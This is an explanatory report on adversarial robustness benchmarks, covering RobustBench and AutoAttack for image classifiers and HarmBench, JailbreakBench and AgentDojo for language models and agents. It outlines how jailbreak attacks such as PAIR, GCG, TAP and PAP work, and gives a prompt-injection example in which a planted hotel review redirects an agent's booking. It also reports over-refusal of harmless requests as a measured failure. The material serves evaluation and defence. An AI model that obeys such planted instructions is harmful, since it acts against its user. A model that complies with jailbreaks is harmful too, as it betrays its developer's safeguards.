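# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for AI systems and the case for public, reproducible evaluation

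## What is an adversarial robustness benchmark?

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test in which evaluators attack an AI system under fixed rules and record how often the attacks succeed. Researchers run these tests on image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories), language models, and AI agents (language models that can also take actions, such as browsing the web or sending email).

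An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make an AI model fail. In the best-known attack on an image classifier, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda (reprinted in *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). The pattern changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon". It changed each colour value by no more than roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and a person sees no difference.

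Goodfellow and colleagues computed the pattern from the model itself. For each pixel, the gradient of the model's error shows whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would make the answer worse. They moved every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that makes it worse, so the pattern is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error. Each change is negligible, but their effects add up. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes together shift the output by ε × m × n. This total grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. The researchers hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for the effects to add up in the same way.

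Language models face other kinds of attack, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, a hotel owner might plant a sentence in a review telling any AI that reads it to stop summarising and do something else. When someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the hotel's reviews, the model receives both the request and the planted instruction as text, and it may follow the wrong one. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and uses an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

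### Attacks and accidents

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps performing when someone is trying to make it fail. Machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" when there is no attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images look a little different from those the model learned from, so its answers may get worse. Noise in the data can have the same effect.

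An average score is sensible for measuring robustness to noise and changed conditions, because nobody is choosing the inputs. An attacker does choose them, so the worst case matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who searches for one may find it straight away.

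Training on noise doesn't protect networks well against attacks either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then attacked them with the method described above. An ordinarily trained network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. Networks trained on digits with two kinds of random noise did about as badly, getting 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, because random changes mostly cancel out while the attacker's changes add up. A network trained on adversarial examples got only 17.9% wrong. That figure makes the network look more robust than it is, because it was trained and tested on the same attack, a practice Carlini and colleagues warn against. This caveat doesn't explain the poor results from training on noise.

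### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark starts from a set of test cases. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and 1,000 larger ones from ImageNet. For a language model, the test cases are goals that an attacker might have, often written as harmful requests. These are easy to choose badly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests on political activities, only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Some evaluators keep a hidden test set, which neither developers nor the public can see.

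The next component is the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as having a malicious program pass as harmless. For images, the attacker's changes are usually limited by distance. The altered picture x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and under the common "ℓ∞" version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

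A white-box attack is made with access to the model's internal parameters, and a black-box attack is made without it. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's probabilities for each category, those who see only its final answer, and those who build a substitute model from the training data and hope that attacks that work on the substitute also work on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume, as cryptographers have long done, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

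A benchmark's attacks can be static or adaptive. With a static attack set, evaluators apply the same fixed collection of attacks to every system, which takes little work and treats all systems alike. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Adaptive attacks take more expert labour and are harder to standardise, but real attackers adapt, and Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

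Attacks also need a budget that limits how far they may alter the input and how many steps or queries they may use. Dong and colleagues found that changing the size of the permitted alteration or the number of steps can change which of two defences looks stronger. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that some attacks restart themselves internally or tune their own settings, and so use more computation than competing attacks in a way that is easy to miss.

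The scoring rule defines what counts as a successful attack. For an image classifier this is simple, since the label is either right or wrong. For a language model, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to assess the answer and decide whether the attack succeeded. Judges make mistakes, and may make different ones on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems and the judge assesses 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other. The judge wrongly flags harmless answers more often for the first system and misses real successes more often for the second.

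Finally, the evaluators decide which materials to release, if any, such as the test cases, the attack code, the judge and the models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), for example, published a ranking of image classifiers together with more than 80 of the models. A written description is a poor substitute for these materials. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that tried to check a group of published defences and spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them.

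### Three scores and their denominators

Let N be the number of test inputs, xᵢ one of them, yᵢ its correct label, xᵢ′ the attacked version, and C(x) the label that the classifier gives to x. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right:

Clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

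Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the attacks tried:

Robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xᵢ′) = yᵢ]

If the evaluators try several attacks, an input counts as right only when every attack fails. Finding the model's true accuracy under attack would require checking every alteration that the threat model permits, which Croce and colleagues note is generally not feasible. The published number is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it.

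Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its goal. Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks as

Attack success rate = (1/M) Σ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ]

where M is the number of inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. Cinà and colleagues instead divide by the whole data set and count every input that ends up with a wrong label.

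If model A classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack turns 360 of those into errors, 540 remain correct, so its robust accuracy is 54%. The first definition of attack success rate divides the 360 new errors by the 900 images the model originally got right, which gives 40%. The second divides all 460 errors by all 1,000 images, which gives 46%, because it also counts the 100 images that were already wrong and stay wrong. Two laboratories could therefore run the same attack on the same model and publish success rates six percentage points apart.

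Equal figures can also mislead. Suppose a weaker model, B, classifies 600 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 240 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Turned into errors | 360 | 240 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 54% | 36% |
| Attack success, counting only images right before the attack | 40% | 40% |
| Attack success, counting all 1,000 images | 46% | 64% |

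On the first definition the models tie at 40%, even though A classifies 50% more images correctly under attack than the other model. Both definitions are valid. The first measures only the damage the attack does, while the second measures the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong under attack. But "40%" alone could mean either, and readers can't compare it with another figure unless they know what it is a percentage of. The literature has no settled convention. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly, and Dong and colleagues switch to dividing by all N inputs when the attack is targeted.

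A benchmark for language models also has to set how many times the attacker can try each request. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took that number of tries from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one method got the best of 392 responses to each request and the other got a single response. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. The first method may be better, but we can't tell from these figures. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

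*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) stresses that the size of the test matters too. A robust accuracy of 54% measured on 1,000 randomly chosen images has a margin of error of about three percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. On 50 images the margin is about fourteen points, which is larger than most differences that a ranking would show.

### Repeatable and reproducible

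If a score depends on so many choices, a second team should be able to check it. But the terms for this kind of checking have no agreed definitions. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" from six contexts and found them incompatible with one another.

Computer scientists often use the definitions of "reproduce" and "replicate" from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines reproducing a result as an independent group obtaining the same result with the original authors' code and data, and replicating it as the group doing so with materials it developed entirely by itself. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round.

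Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility differently. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) explains that the field's official vocabulary, from the international committee JCGM, treats both as kinds of precision, meaning how closely a series of measurements agree. Repeatability is measured with the same operators, procedure and equipment in the same place over a short time, and reproducibility with different locations, operators and measuring systems. A metrologist who hears that a benchmark score is reproducible may therefore expect it to hold on different test equipment, when a second laboratory has only rerun the first one's code.

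From here on, this report follows computing usage, in which a result is repeatable if the same team obtains it again with the same set-up, and reproducible if a different team obtains it from the materials supplied. Both definitions must allow a stated margin of difference between results, since many language models give varying answers to an identical input. A reproducible score can still be misleading if the test cases are poorly chosen or the attacks are weak, because a second team using the same materials will repeat those flaws.

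What do the scores show about a system that real attackers will attack in ways the benchmark left out? What can a regulator do with the scores, now that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk AI systems, which include some medical devices and credit-scoring tools? And what are the risks of publishing the attacks and test cases, which let an honest team check a result but may be just as useful to someone trying to break the system?

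## How is the robustness of image classifiers measured?

RobustBench, the main public ranking of image classifiers under attack, is a website that orders models by robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. RobustBench's largest leaderboard uses the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten categories, such as cats and ships. Other leaderboards use CIFAR-100, with 100 categories, and ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and larger photographs.

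Developers who want a model on the list file a request in the project's code repository. Croce and colleagues, who set up the benchmark, ask for a public paper describing the method and a copy of the trained model, which the developers need not release to the public. The organisers then attack the model themselves instead of relying on the developers' own figures. If the developers don't supply a copy but have run the standard attacks, the organisers will list the model temporarily, but they mark its score "unverified" and may remove it later. The threat model is white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model, although one of the standard attacks uses only the model's outputs.

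### How much the attacker may change

Each pixel in an ordinary digital photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. Image-classification software usually rescales these values to between 0 and 1, so one level becomes 1/255. On CIFAR-10 the limit is ε = 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower any value by up to eight levels. For example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Eight levels is only about 3% of the full range, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the picture at once. On ImageNet the limit is four levels.

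RobustBench also has leaderboards that limit the total change, known as the ℓ2 distance:

√(Σ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)²) ≤ 0.5

Here xᵢ and xᵢ′ are one colour value before and after the attack. Under this rule the attacker can change a single value by about 127 levels and leave the others unchanged, or change every value in the picture by about 2.3 levels. Changing every value by eight levels would give a total of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. A score from an ℓ2 leaderboard is therefore not comparable with one from the main leaderboard, and is usually higher.

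Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier research, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter what the picture shows.

### AutoAttack

The organisers test each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because developers kept overestimating their own defences. Most developers were using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues many times. At each step, the attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, then brings any value that has passed the limit back within it. The result depends heavily on the step size, which somebody has to choose, and a bad choice makes the model look more robust than it is.

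Two of AutoAttack's components, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, exploring widely at first and making finer adjustments later. They begin with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and check their progress at fixed points in a run of 100 steps. They halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check increased the error, or if the step size didn't change at the last check and the search has found no new best image since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far.

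APGD-CE tries to maximise the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model is so confident that p is very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the model's raw scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers.

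APGD-DLR gets round the problem by maximising a ratio, the "difference of logits ratio":

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The z values are the model's raw scores for the categories. The numerator contains z_y, the score of the correct category, and max z_i, the highest score of any other category. The denominator contains the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio becomes positive when a wrong category scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets nine wrong categories in turn. One model that Croce and Hein tested still classified 89.48% of the pictures correctly when attacked with APGD-CE, but none when attacked with APGD-DLR.

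The "fast adaptive boundary" attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change to a picture that produces a wrong label. It treats the boundary between the correct category and a chosen wrong one as if it were flat, moves the picture towards that boundary, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within the limit.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture, checks the model's scores after each change, and keeps the changes that move the model closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries. This search is less efficient than one that follows gradients, but it isn't affected when a model's gradients are useless.

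AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. A picture counts as correct only if all four fail. Against one defence from 2019, APGD-CE alone left 59.09% of pictures correctly classified, APGD-DLR 33.61%, FAB 31.19% and Square Attack 64.22%. Together they left 29.35%, which is lower than any single result because the attacks succeeded on different pictures. The defence's developers had reported 58.6%.

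Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models without tuning it. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than thirty for eight of those. Even so, they recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

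### Exclusions, warnings and corrections

Some models make standard attacks fail without being any more robust, and Croce and colleagues exclude the designs that most often do this from their leaderboard. They exclude models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. For example, if a model rounds its input to a few coarse levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, even though a slightly larger change might flip the label. They also exclude models with random components, which may give the same picture different labels on different runs and so change the meaning of robust accuracy. Finally, they exclude models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, because calculating gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a lot of computing power. They accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a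 narrower list with reliable scores, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a dependable standard test for the excluded models.

A model can satisfy all the rules and still get too high a score, so AutoAttack includes a warning. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient-based attacks, so it should normally add little to what they achieve. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than another 0.2 points, something is probably wrong with the gradients, and the leaderboard flags the result as potentially unreliable. This happened with k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack found 18.50%, and the figure fell to 7.40% when the organisers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one.

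The maintainers of RobustBench also invite outsiders to submit better attacks, including adaptive ones. The leaderboard shows each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known robust accuracy, and uses the second figure to rank the models.

This rule has decided who is in first place. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced an add-on for classifiers that developers have already trained to resist attacks. It blocks small variations in the network's internal signals around their average values, and the paper cites the RobustBench rankings as evidence that it improves robustness. But where the add-on blocks variation, it also makes the gradient zero. Attackers can work around this by substituting a smooth approximation for the blocked part when they compute gradients. The scores on RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard then look like this:

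| Model | Without the add-on | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three models scored one to two points higher than the originals under AutoAttack, but lower than the originals under the better attack. The leaderboards show no warning on any of these entries, so the automatic check isn't enough to catch overestimates, and the benchmark depends on someone choosing to attack the top models.

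### The leaderboard from 2020 to 2026

An early version of RobustBench, from around the end of 2020, drew on just over 30 recent papers. Its leading CIFAR-10 model had 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% robust accuracy. By October 2021, Croce and colleagues had published more than 120 evaluations across all the leaderboards, but only six were for attacks on ImageNet models. The best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy had risen by less than a percentage point, to 66.56%.

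In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed 98 defended models and one ordinary classifier for comparison. The ordinary one classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. The leading entries in 2026 were:

| Data set | Limit per colour value | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
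| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L with the MeanSparse add-on | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figures come from Bunzel, who used only AutoAttack results. Better attacks lowered the accuracy of the other models with this add-on by between two and just over three percentage points, so the 62.12% may also be too high.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. A well-known training method from 2018 scores 44.04% on the current leaderboard, and one from 2019 scores 59.53%. The record then rose from 65.87% in October 2020 to 73.71% in 2024, and it hasn't moved since. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 model in first place, and Bunzel noted a month later that RobustBench contained no model newer than 2024. The methods may have reached a limit, or researchers may have lost interest in a set of small photographs or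 stopped submitting their models.

There is some direct evidence of a limit from the team that built the leading model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. With training images of ideal quality, it reduces to

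L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the model's error on a measure that combines attacked and unaltered images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The researchers estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The leading model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

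The forecast extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion and covers one family of networks and one style of training. A better method could change it. But it suggests that simply scaling up current methods won't improve robustness much further.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier. Many researchers attribute this gap to a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. According to the theoretical argument, which Bunzel traces to Tsipras and colleagues (2019), an ordinary classifier gains accuracy from any pattern that tends to accompany a label, even a very faint one. A small change to the picture can reverse a faint pattern, so a robust classifier has to ignore such patterns and loses the accuracy they bring. Other researchers disagree that the trade-off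 is inherent. Pang and colleagues (2022), whom Bunzel also cites, argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals.

How much accuracy a robust model loses on unaltered images depends on which ordinary classifier it is compared with. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier. It is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary classifier on RobustBench's own list, but that classifier is a smaller network trained on much less data. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with several baselines. The models on each of four leaderboards trailed the best ordinary classifier by an average of between 7.7 and 29.5 points, with the largest gap on CIFAR-100. Much of this reflects differences in network design. The average gaps were between 4.0 and 14.0 points among the 90 models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of the same design.

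One robust ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off between robustness and accuracy than it seems, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' ImageNet accuracies from an older training recipe, although an improved one was available.

Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together over time. The 2018 method scores 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust, and the current leader scores higher on both. Croce and colleagues found in 2021 that extra training data reduced the trade-off between the two. Combining models can also reduce it. MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single robust network of similar design scores 93.25% and 70.69%, so the blend gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

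A developer choosing a model today should expect to lose some clean accuracy. These results don't show that the loss is unavoidable, since they cover only the methods people have tried.

### What the benchmark doesn't test

A change of eight levels is small, and robust accuracy can fall sharply when the limit is higher. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 23.78% at a limit of 8/255, 10.93% at 16/255 and 4.13% at 32/255.

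The eight-level limit also excludes some changes that leave a picture recognisable. A small sticker on a road sign may alter a few hundred pixels by far more than eight levels, yet a driver can still read the sign. Rotating a picture slightly also breaks the limit wherever a dark edge moves onto a light background. Croce and colleagues listed patches and combinations of several kinds of change as possible additions to the benchmark, and acknowledged research on rotations and colour shifts.

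RobustBench gives an attacker more control over the image than someone attacking through a physical object would have. The benchmark feeds the altered pixel values straight into the classifier. When someone prints a pattern and puts it on an object, the camera's angle, the distance and the light all affect how the pattern appears in the picture.

The benchmark tests the classifier separately from the system that uses it. In a car, other software may process the picture first, other sensors may contradict the label, and the car may slow down when confidence is low. The rest of the system can prevent a classification error from causing harm, but it can also add weaknesses.

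An average score on the benchmark can hide uneven performance. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely between categories and was particularly poor for deer. A developer whose system has to recognise one important category would need to look at the results for that category separately.

RobustBench also has common-corruption leaderboards, which involve no attacker. They report a model's average accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, fog or similar problems at several levels of severity. Croce and colleagues found that models trained to resist attacks, particularly under the ℓ2 limit, tended to do better on these images than ordinary models. Training on corrupted images seems to help much less against attacks, since training on random noise did almost nothing to protect the digit-reading networks of Goodfellow and colleagues.

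### Are small changes a fair minimum test?

Croce and colleagues agree that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, but they defend the benchmark by calling robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". On this view, a classifier that fails on changes people can't notice will also fail against a more ambitious attacker.

If an attacker can edit the image file, a model's true robust accuracy can't be higher when each pixel value may change by 16 levels than when it may change by eight, because the attacker can always choose to use only eight. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker with a sticker, who can make big visible changes but can't adjust each pixel of the camera's picture separately. A classifier might therefore do badly on RobustBench and still cope with stickers, or the other way round.

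Another difficulty is that benchmarks assume small changes never alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 attacked pictures that the leading model got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label them. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the correct category, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else.

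More than a quarter of the leading model's errors may not be errors. Excluding the pictures behind these errors raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small, and its participants knew what the research was about. AutoAttack computes new pictures for each model, so the result could differ for other models. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that people are more easily fooled by pictures made to attack robust networks, so the problem would get worse as models improve.

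This correction makes the test fairer, but the leading classifier still gets about one in five of the valid pictures wrong. The researchers estimate that people would get fewer than one in 25 wrong. By that estimate, no classifier on the leaderboard would meet a minimum standard of doing as well as a person. RobustBench has no pass mark. A developer can use it to choose the more robust of two classifiers, but would need some other basis for deciding whether 73.71% is good enough for use in a hospital or a car.

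## How is the robustness of language models and AI agents measured?

An attacker on RobustBench may change each colour value in an image by a few levels, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Neither rule works for language models. A limit on the number of changed words would achieve little, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. A jailbreak also usually has no original text to stay close to, since someone who wants a model's help with a fraud can word the request in any way that works.

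Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search:

find P ∈ T* such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

P is the prompt the attacker sends, T* is the set of all texts of any length, LLM(P) is the model's answer, and G is the harmful goal. The search has no boundary comparable to ε, and JUDGE replaces a simple comparison between two labels. Researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. A model might refuse in its first sentence and then comply, or agree to help and produce nonsense, and judges differ on such answers. To make scores comparable, benchmark designers mainly fix the list of harmful goals, the judge and the model's settings.

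### HarmBench

Early research on automated jailbreaks had no common test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the papers they surveyed, and built *HarmBench* to replace them with one.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful "behaviours", or things an attacker might want a model to do: 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests that come with background material, and 110 that come with an image. The researchers started from the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that people often make for innocent reasons, such as writing encryption software, which security engineers do as well as ransomware gangs. They also wanted some requests that a model could help with more than a search engine could. One researcher took random samples of 20 requests from each of two older collections and from HarmBench's requests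 with background material, and tried to fulfil them using Google. This researcher succeeded with 55% and 50% of the requests from the older collections and none of those from HarmBench.

A test has three steps. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The model answers each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) and stopping after 512 tokens. A classifier then marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack success rate for a behaviour is the share of its prompts that succeed. Fixing the length matters because, with the text-matching methods that earlier papers used to judge answers, changing only the length of the answers could shift the success rate by up to 30%.

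The classifier is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the researchers trained for this task. It counts a clear attempt as a success even when the work is poor, such as malicious code with bugs, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. For copyrighted text, a separate program instead checks whether the answer contains the protected passage.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Some of the methods compute a string of text from the model's gradients, much as attacks on image classifiers do. Others use a second language model to write and revise prompts, or reuse prompts that people have written. The simplest method makes the request directly. None of the attacks worked on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one. Within a family of models, robustness did not increase with size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The differences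 between families were large, and the researchers attribute them to training.

They also trained a small model against constantly updated gradient-based attacks. GCG, the main attack of this type, succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The improvement was smaller against attacks that differed from those used in training, such as prompts written by a second model.

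### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench appeared in the same year and is smaller, with 100 behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the behaviours and took the rest from earlier collections, including HarmBench.

Each harmful behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that only reacts to suspicious words will refuse both. The pairs give a quick check for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The organisers flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

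The benchmark fixes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), the sampling settings and the answer length, which is 150 tokens by default. The judge is Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download and which agreed with human labels about as often as GPT-4 did. Researchers may submit prompts from any attack method, and a public repository stores them with the models' answers and the judge's decisions so that others can check and reuse them.

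The first results, from 2024, covered four attacks and four models:

| Share of the 100 behaviours on which the attack succeeded | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model revises the prompt (PAIR) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Text computed from gradients (GCG) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular handwritten template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A handwritten template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

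The first three attacks rarely succeeded against Llama 2, but the fourth succeeded on 90 of the 100 behaviours. Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. A ranking based only on the first three attacks would have put Llama 2 in first place despite both weaknesses.

The two benchmarks also give different results for the same attack and model. GCG succeeded against the same Llama 2 model 31.8% of the time on HarmBench and 3% of the time on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues think the JailbreakBench figures for GCG are lower than earlier ones mainly because its test behaviours are harder and its judge is stricter. The difference in answer length may also contribute. Whatever the cause, a success rate isn't meaningful if only the attack and the model are specified.

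Success rates also do not show how many queries an attack needs, which varies widely. PAIR needed between 30 and 88 queries on average, depending on the model, while GCG needed about 256,000. The random-search attack needed two on Vicuna and about 1,000 on GPT-4, excluding the work of preparing its template.

### Current models and jailbreaks

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. Scores on either benchmark are hard to find for the leading models of 2026, although researchers still use some of the same attacks.

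*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used two attack methods from HarmBench's list. In TAP, a second model explores a branching set of prompts and drops the unpromising ones. In PAP, the attacker rephrases the request using persuasion techniques. The study counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, confirmed it. On identical sets of test cases, the two methods together succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust, and the difference came mostly from PAP.

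These rates are far below the 34% that PAIR achieved against GPT-4 in 2024. Models have probably improved, but we can't tell by how much, because the requests, the attacks and the judges all changed. Requiring four votes out of five also lowers the rate by design.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions, looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many harmful requests) that would elicit help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found none below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage when the attacker can keep trying,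 but like robust accuracy, it can only fall as people find better attacks.

### AgentDojo

An AI agent reads material from outside the conversation, so someone other than the user can attack it. It also takes actions, which are often easier to check than free text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around both facts.

AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In each test, the agent receives a user task, such as booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. The evaluators plant an instruction in something the agent will read during the task, such as a hotel review. The instruction is to carry out a different task, which Debenedetti and colleagues call the injection task, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. The agent then works through the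 user task, choosing which tools to use and in what order. When it finishes, a program checks which bookings exist in the simulated environment.

The designers chose a program to judge the results because the attacks are meant to redirect any language model that reads them. An attack good enough to fool the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

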